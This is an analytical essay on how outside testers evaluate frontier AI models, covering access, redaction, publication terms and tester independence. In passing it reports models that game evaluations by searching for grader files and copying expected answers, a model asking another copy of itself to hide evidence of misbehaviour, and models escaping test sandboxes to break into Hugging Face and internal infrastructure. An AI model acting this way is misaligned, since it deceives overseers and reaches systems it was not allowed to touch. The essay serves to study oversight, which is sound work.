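Evaluation awareness also seems to be becoming more common. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py", which might contain the program that marks their answers. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed. These figures come from different models, so they don't measure how fast awareness is growing.

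A tester who reads the chain of thought can detect awareness only if the model puts it into words. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in its model Claude Mythos Preview. It compared contrasting sets of prompts to build probes, which are simple detectors that read the model's activations, and used another tool to translate activations into text. The rate of unspoken awareness was 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model wrote down. In later work with a different translation tool, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

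Such tools can give wrong results, and a sign of awareness does not prove that the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore also suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators should have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested during its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It suggests isolated testing environments to protect the developer's secrets.

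Apollo does this kind of testing and would benefit from the access it asks for. It also goes beyond its evidence in telling evaluators to assume that a model's awareness of being tested always affects the results of black-box tests. But its demand for equal access is reasonable. If Anthropic needed to suppress that awareness to learn how its own model behaves, an outside tester who can't do so has weaker evidence for the same conclusion. O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that policymakers should also strengthen safeguards after release, which would limit the harm from a model that behaved well only in its tests.

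### More access, but no firm measurement

OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol for its test in June 2026, along with a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to its Codex software for running the model, answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents inside the company. METR's access to the model itself was still black-box on the scale of Charnock and colleagues.

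This access did not give METR a robust estimate of the model's time horizon. Its three estimates differed only in how it scored the model's cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours under a third scoring method. Discarding the attempts left several of the long tasks with no data.

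Deeper access could not have fixed this measurement. If a model copies the expected answer from hidden code, its reasoning text may show the tester that it cheated, but not whether it could have solved the task honestly. The model's activations probably wouldn't show that either. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and of its own instructions can affect how often a model cheats. That is a fault in the test, and a tester can correct it without the developer's help.

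METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. That judgement rested partly on scores OpenAI supplied, so information from the company was more useful on this question than access to the model.

The incident information that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these attempts, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

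That inference is open to doubt, since a company that catches clumsy concealment might still miss skilful concealment. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, criticises similar claims by Anthropic and METR that their assessments would reliably reveal a dangerous tendency. It argues that such claims get only weak support from current tests of what models can do and from auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Anthropic is only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

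### What a release test leaves out

Companies use their models internally before they sell them, so a test shortly before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong in that period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives several examples: a thief could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training. Apollo Research expects the most advanced future systems to spend long periods inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. Developers have a strong incentive to use such systems for their own research, where competitors and outside overseers can't see them.

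The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing internal tests, and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

Testing release candidates, however thoroughly, would not have covered that research model, because OpenAI was not releasing it. Some evaluators argue more generally that checks at the end of development miss behaviour that appears during training or internal use.

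However, the release test of a related model had given a partial warning. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails also took part in the incident, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. METR had reported on 26 June that Sol cheated frequently. But its report describes no check of whether OpenAI's isolated test environments would contain a model that tried to get out, and the models reached Hugging Face because those environments failed to contain them.

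To find such weaknesses, testers have to examine the company as well as the model. After the incident, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR has also proposed routinely assessing what happens inside developers. Assessors would analyse internal incidents, including whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems. They would also examine whether internal AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

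Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that outsiders should examine the training process too. According to the paper, a scheming model can get past tests of its final checkpoint only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave unnoticed and testers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. The same model might be much easier to catch during training, because it would still be learning to deceive its graders and would probably write down some of its reasoning about how to deceive them before it became practised.

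Apollo's author thinks, though with great uncertainty, that there is a more than 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect at the end. The best evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that some of their models reason about how graders will mark them, and that this tendency appears to increase during training.

Outsiders could begin by testing intermediate checkpoints, and later inspect training data and the developer's decisions. Those decisions matter because a developer that sees alarming reasoning in a model may add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. One such correction may be sensible, but after many, the developer may have selected a model that has just learned to make its reasoning look harmless. A tester who sees only the final model can't tell how many corrections came before it.

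These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. But they would require access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Testers also can't check whether their methods would detect a model that learned to scheme in ordinary training, because nobody has yet found one.

### The case for a narrow scope

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to the developers' own safety work. Its guidance says that internal teams know their systems and development processes well, and that outsiders may help most in specialised or classified areas where a developer lacks data or expertise. On this view, CAISI is right to concentrate on national security. Experts on computer intrusion can draw sound conclusions about hacking, but they could add little to a developer's own work on medical errors. The Forum's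 members have an interest in limiting what outsiders examine, but CAISI's discovery of new flaws in ChatGPT Agent shows that specialists are useful.

Security is another reason to limit testers' access. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version for a cyberattack. A tester who works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. They think technical and legal protections can probably manage these risks.

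Apollo Research is less optimistic about protecting secrets that are easy to remember. A developer can protect a huge set of training data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much a tester can copy. These measures can't protect a clever training method that fits into two sentences, because a tester who reads it will remember it.

Testers also need to keep some test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a tester sends the questions through the developer's servers, the developer could read them and later train a model to answer them. A tester could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but that requires the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which developers almost never hand over.

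In a 2026 pilot with Google, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops methods for auditing AI, tested Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its own secrets from AVERI. The pilot used hardware that can prove which program it is running. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the pilot left some things unverified and that its guarantees still depended partly on Google. The pilot shows that secrecy need not rule out every outside test on hidden questions, but keeping test prompts private is a much smaller task than opening up a training run.

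Deeper access can also make the test more dangerous. OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents, separate from the one at Hugging Face, in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. It blamed the test configurations and controls, together with the growing abilities of recent models. A tester who asks for a highly capable model without safeguards therefore needs to be able to contain it.

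Finally, a narrow test is easier to repeat on one model after another. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results vary for more reasons as a test expands from a model to a system and then to several systems working together. Testers who keep the tasks and software the same can more easily attribute a change in the score to the model. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves outside the settings of a test. Keeping the settings the same also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one model may cheat far more than another, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

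## What testers may publish

A buyer can use a tester's finding only if someone publishes it. Several things can prevent that: a contract, the developer's right to approve the text, redaction, a summary that the developer writes itself, government classification, and the tester's own caution. Some of these leave the reader with less information than others.

### How findings stay private

The most complete barrier to publication is a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids a tester to reveal what it learns. METR ran its 2023 pilots under such agreements. Readers can infer nothing from the silence of a tester that has signed one, and may not even know that a test took place.

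A developer with a right of approval reads the tester's report before publication and can object to it. Criticism in an approved report is fairly credible, because the developer had a chance to stop it. Praise is less credible, because the reader can't see whether an earlier draft was harsher.

Redaction is the removal of text before publication. If the publisher marks each gap and gives a reason, readers know roughly how much is missing and what it concerns. But only someone who has read the missing passage can tell whether it would change the conclusion.

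The developer often writes the account that most people see. OpenAI publishes summaries of outside tests in its system cards, and supports testers publishing more after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". A reader can usually believe an embarrassing detail in such a summary, because the developer had no reason to invent it. Omissions are harder to interpret. For example, the summary of GPT-6 Astra's system card doesn't mention the supply-chain attacks.

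The public learns even less when results are classified. A government may classify a test because the result is alarming or because the test questions would help an attacker, so the secrecy isn't evidence that the model is safe or dangerous.

Testers also set their own limits on sharing information. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can read its output. This protects the developer, but presumably leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

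In its policy, METR warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because if they denied access whenever they lacked it, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had it. METR also tells staff to base comments about developers on public information, and to avoid remarks such as "no lab has anything close to this ability" outside official communications. A METR researcher may therefore leave someone else's claim about the state of AI uncorrected despite knowing that it is wrong.

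### From secret pilots to published terms

METR published its later reports under nondisclosure agreements too, but it now tells readers what the developer could control. After the GPT-5 evaluation of August 2025, Sato listed METR's redactions: details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. In November 2025, METR opened its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

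The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes the same note and explains it more frankly. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check for confidential information, not approve conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions or takeaways as a result of the review, and that it was free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

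The difference between the understanding and the legal right matters most when a finding is bad. An informal understanding is easy for a developer to honor when the tester concludes that a model is not significantly beyond the state of the art, as METR did here. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company would have behaved if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release and had needed confidential evidence to show it.

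METR used another arrangement for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Readers therefore don't have to guess whether other redactions mattered, though they still have to trust METR's statement.

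### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show this procedure in the most detail. A risk report is the company's own argument that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR read versions that were not public and commented on the argument and the redactions.

The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concerns sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It published the report on 28 October 2025, together with an internal review and one by METR.

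According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft with the proposed redactions marked. The team also read an unredacted draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds.

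METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. At first, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had managed to interview only one, who gave no substantially different account.

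METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

- **Scope:** how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

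METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that no text is missing elsewhere. Anthropic said it removed the text to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the missing text, and thought that disclosing it would have brought little benefit or even done harm.

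The materiality criterion produced the most useful information. METR's view of Opus 4 depended partly on how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability over an earlier model, and its view of Opus 4.1 depended on how that model differed from Opus 4. Anthropic had redacted both explanations. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise them, and the final report discloses that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better methods. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence supported the conclusion, but not the estimate itself, which METR could not directly verify.

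METR published the full list of assumptions but did not disclose Anthropic's answers, including which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. It also acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that the procedure would not work if a developer tried to game it.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as their mutual nondisclosure agreement required, and made no changes.

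#### March 2026: five redactions

METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The first covers the draft Anthropic originally sent, and the second covers the draft Anthropic revised after reading METR's criticism. METR recommends the first. It dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second and lists them all, so readers can see which objections Anthropic met by changing its text. After the earlier review, readers had learned only that the count had fallen from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9.

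METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applies the same four criteria to five redacted passages. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, although one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons", and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

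These corrections are small, but a reader who saw only the footnotes could not have made them. METR also wrote that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions.

METR had to reword one minor criticism in its review to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it told readers that it had done so.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers should have been public. In several places METR marked an objection as resolved by private correspondence, sometimes without repeating what Anthropic had written. The four criteria leave this gap because they apply only to text that Anthropic removed from its report. A developer could keep its redactions few and well justified by leaving sensitive matters out of the report from the start.

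#### May 2026: nothing to redact

A report can have few redactions and still rely on unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that deals with AI automating research. The review notes that this part had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the part relied substantially on evidence that only Anthropic had, including internal tests and a survey of 16 employees. METR again did not judge whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

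Anthropic had written that none of the survey participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which was the threshold. Five of them had first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. So 15 participants had put the chance below 50%, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also saw the questionnaire, where the lowest option was "<50% chance", so the answers could reflect any estimate from 0% to 50%.

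METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on that evidence alone. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, as it could the one in March, but let METR publish it without redactions. This is decent evidence that Anthropic did not use its rights to suppress criticism, at least when the final verdict was in its favour.

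#### Later reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the same veto in October, but expected different terms in future. The terms had changed by 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

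| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | What METR reported about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal review, written answers, interviews | Publication review | None |
| March 2026 | Full report, internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | One minor point reworded |
| May 2026 | Supplementary document and material from March | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
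| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor rewording |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Review describes all redactions that mattered to the conclusions |

METR gained more freedom to describe what had been redacted, but the redactions also grew. The November review accompanied a much larger investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR had deep access to the company. METR wrote that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR still published an unwelcome conclusion, that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Readers can take this seriously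 as METR's judgement, but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

All five reviews were published, so they can't show how often developers use a veto. A developer that blocks a whole report also blocks the report's note about the developer's rights. Anthropic reduced this problem in March and May by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had then vetoed the review, outsiders could have asked why it hadn't been published.

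### Secrecy in government testing

Government testers can have better reasons than a company for withholding results, but outsiders are less able to judge those reasons. METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions, but nobody has done the same for the American government's tests.

CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but that total doesn't show how many the public can read, and the centre has reportedly stopped publishing its research. Its best-documented findings are two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the details are known because OpenAI described them. A buyer therefore can't calculate what share of CAISI's bad findings become public.

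The newer American process is deliberately more secretive. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, lets the government ask for up to 30 days' early access to models with strong cyber abilities. It leaves the classified benchmark to a small group of national security officials.

The public can't see the questions, the threshold or the scores. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. An announcement that a model was covered would not reveal how capable it was at cyberattacks. If there was no announcement, the model might have fallen short of the threshold, the developer might not have taken part, or the designation might be secret.

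The framework that implements the order, which officials finalised on 3 August, was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

In a critique published on 9 October, the Federation objected that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard. It also criticised the lack of criteria for trusted partners, without which nobody can check whether the government chose them sensibly. The choice matters commercially because a trusted partner gets a powerful model before its competitors do.

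Under one proposal, the Department of Defense would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and staff who already work on AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

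The proposal would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. But those contracts also weaken the proposal. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so the assessors would be independent of developers but not of the department whose work they checked. They might still catch technical errors. The public would gain less because it would still not see the benchmark, though an assessor could confirm that the test measured what the NSA claimed.

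A government tester with a security mission can publish a damaging result about a named product, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. But the institute did not name the models in its jailbreak results.

### Results that arrive after the launch

A finding that is published weeks after a launch can't help the first buyers. Readers can compare the timing of several publications and launches using the dates in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* and in its list of posts.

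| Publication | Model's release | Date of publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| METR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | At least 5 weeks |
| METR on GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| METR's sabotage review for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 5 weeks |
| METR's automated research review for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 13 weeks |
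| AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |

The GPT-5 report shows that a tester can publish on launch day even when the developer has to approve the text. When a tester's report is delayed, buyers can often read about the same tests in the developer's system card. But until the AI Security Institute published its own account of Astra, buyers had mostly the developer's version.

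The two reviews of Opus 4.6 are late for another reason. They assess Anthropic's argument about risk, and METR received the drafts only after the launch. METR also used the model's record after launch as evidence. In March, it wrote that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident in its conclusion. In May, it again relied on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated research.

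A delay in publication can be justified if the tester has found a flaw that attackers could use and the developer needs time to repair it. The public could still learn on launch day that the tester had found a serious flaw and would publish the details by a certain date.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing some findings, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak or a list of what a company's monitoring misses, would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Testers also have to keep their test questions private and protect what they know from theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

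Developers also have trade secrets to keep from competitors, such as how much computation went into a model and which training methods worked. A tester may need these details to judge whether a new model is much more capable than the last.

The most practical argument for confidentiality is that developers would refuse access without it. METR values companies being able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on, and thinks it very reasonable for companies to check a report for secrets. It also prefers trying out evaluations now to waiting for a formal oversight relationship. The 2025 sabotage review supports the argument for confidentiality. METR's confidential questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained the model, which benefited everyone who read the final report. Anthropic might have answered more vaguely, or refused to answer, if the tester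 had insisted on publishing every answer.

None of this requires keeping the terms of the test secret. Neither attackers nor competitors gain anything from learning that a developer had a veto. METR has disclosed such terms for several developers' models without losing access, which suggests that companies can accept this. The same holds for announcing a review when it begins.

Marking redactions with a label such as "training methods" also usually reveals little, and an outsider who has read the redacted passage can state whether it matters. Sometimes marking a redaction reveals more. If a tester says that its view of a model's ability depends on one redacted number, competitors learn that the number is remarkable. But testers could handle such cases individually, so they don't justify leaving every redaction unmarked.

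Publishing the questions without the answers is less useful than publishing both. Other experts can use METR's checklist to judge whether METR asked the right questions, and employees who know the facts can notice that their company should have answered differently. But readers can't tell which assumptions the developer confirmed and which it declined to confirm. METR could state how many assumptions the developer confirmed, or which questions the developer refused to answer, wherever that would not reveal the secret.

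Anthropic's own rules now cover how it handles redactions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can change such a policy again, but outsiders can at least hold it to a rule it has published.

These disclosures address most of the case for secrecy when the hidden material is marginal, as METR judged it to be in March 2026. They work less well when the hidden material is the main evidence, as in November. Readers can then learn from an honest note about redactions how much they have to trust the tester, but they can't check whether the tester was right. The same would be true of a classified benchmark, even if the government published everything except the questions and scores.

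## Whether a tester that depends on the developer can be independent

When the main evidence for a finding is secret, readers have to trust the tester's judgement, and nearly every tester needs something from the developer it is judging. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests and keep working over time. By this definition, honest testers may still lack independence, because someone else can stop their work.

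Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. This follows in part from how they define independence. They saw a similar division of labour when national AI institutes tested models together. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers built tasks and translated test data, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. Kenya may therefore have been unable to repeat the test alone.

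### How a report can soften without a lie

Testers make many judgement calls that could reasonably go either way. For example, METR published all three of its very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a tester reporting only one could have defended several choices. A tester who didn't want to offend the developer might pick the least alarming one and sincerely believe it was the best.

Adan and colleagues cite Whittaker's 2021 argument that researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access. Such a tester might judge a borderline result in the model's favor, or leave an awkward question for the next evaluation. Outsiders could check whether developers give testers less access after harsh reports than after mild ones, and whether a tester's reports become milder after it loses and regains access. They could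 also compare METR's 12 partnership reports with the three it wrote without company involvement, but the two groups cover different developers and models, so a difference in tone wouldn't prove much.

A tester paid by the developer has to think about the next contract. It could tell the truth but answer only the questions the developer asked, or stop investigating an odd result when the paid hours run out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same transcripts to a team the developer pays and a team it doesn't, then comparing how serious each team finds the model's behaviour.

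Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of specialists. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the British institute pays technical experts double the regular civil-service salary, but that leading AI companies pay significantly more. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may interpret an ambiguous transcript much as that developer's staff would. If this happens often, evaluators who later joined a developer should have written milder reports about that developer than their colleagues did. Testers also depend on the developer's current employees, who know what happened during training and can choose whether to explain it.

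An institute inside a government answers to ministers, who may want a developer's cooperation or an ally's goodwill. It might hold back a report until a negotiation is over, or attribute a weakness to AI models in general instead of naming the product tested. Outsiders could detect such delays if the institute published the dates when it finished each report and when officials cleared it for release.

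Nobody seems to have made these comparisons for AI testers. The evidence consists of a few recent cases and some better studies of other industries.

### How Britain lost and regained access

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the launch as the first time Anthropic had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release evaluations. It cites a *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations did get access.

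In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute explained that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. The institute didn't say in the letter why Anthropic had excluded non-US organisations, and Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic hadn't given the institute a reason.

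On 24 September, Politico reported a broader restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or the American review of Astra had come first.

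Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. By his count, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that he didn't name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access.

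The only model Narayan named was Gemini 4 Argon, which is Google's. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Narayan's example doesn't show that those two companies had resumed sharing their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But the gap in access to Mythos 5.1 had begun more than three weeks before the first of those reports.

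The evidence suggests that Anthropic's decision followed from American policy. No other foreign organisation had the model either, and in June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from the previous version, Mythos 5, altogether. But the decision could also look like punishment, because the institute had recently published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. A developer that wanted to punish a tester could do it in the same way, without giving a reason. The institute's staff might not be able to tell whether they were being punished, and that uncertainty could make them more cautious next time.

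The case shows that access without a legal right can end even when the tester has done nothing wrong and the developer has no complaint. The White House didn't have to change a law or cancel an agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and could gain it only through legislation. Narayan credited the recovery to weeks of diplomacy, including a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles. He also warned, with good reason, that Britain has to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome, since the next restriction might require another round of lobbying.

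A British law would solve only part of this. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't make an American company break American export rules. If those rules prevented testing, the company might have to stay out of the British market. The testers' loss of access would at least be visible, and the developer would lose British sales.

So far the government hasn't taken that step. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said Narayan's October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the government institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw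 a line in the sand*.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts model access and free tokens from developers. Adan and colleagues would call this partial control. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, whereas a provider can withdraw credits at any time.

METR could probably afford to lose the free tokens. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. But it can't buy access to a model that the developer hasn't released, so developers can still put pressure on it over access. For its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the agreement was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text, Tom's Guide reports.

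Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think METR isn't financially independent either. Sacks cites METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Both statements can be true, because a developer's investors aren't necessarily its executives. METR could answer the criticism more fully by publishing its large donors' stakes in AI companies and by not letting staff with close ties to a developer evaluate that developer's models.

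Other evaluators, such as Vals AI, are for-profit companies. Vals, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors presumably expect it to find paying customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Fathom promotes government licensing of evaluators, so Freedman has a proposal to advance, but the incentive he describes is familiar from the theory of capture.

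### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models from inside Anthropic, which made the relationship between payment and independence a public issue. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly.

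The main objection is that Accenture and Anthropic do other business together. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies had also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could reduce Accenture's sales. This could matter even if Anthropic put no pressure on the evaluators, because an Accenture executive could see the risk without being told.

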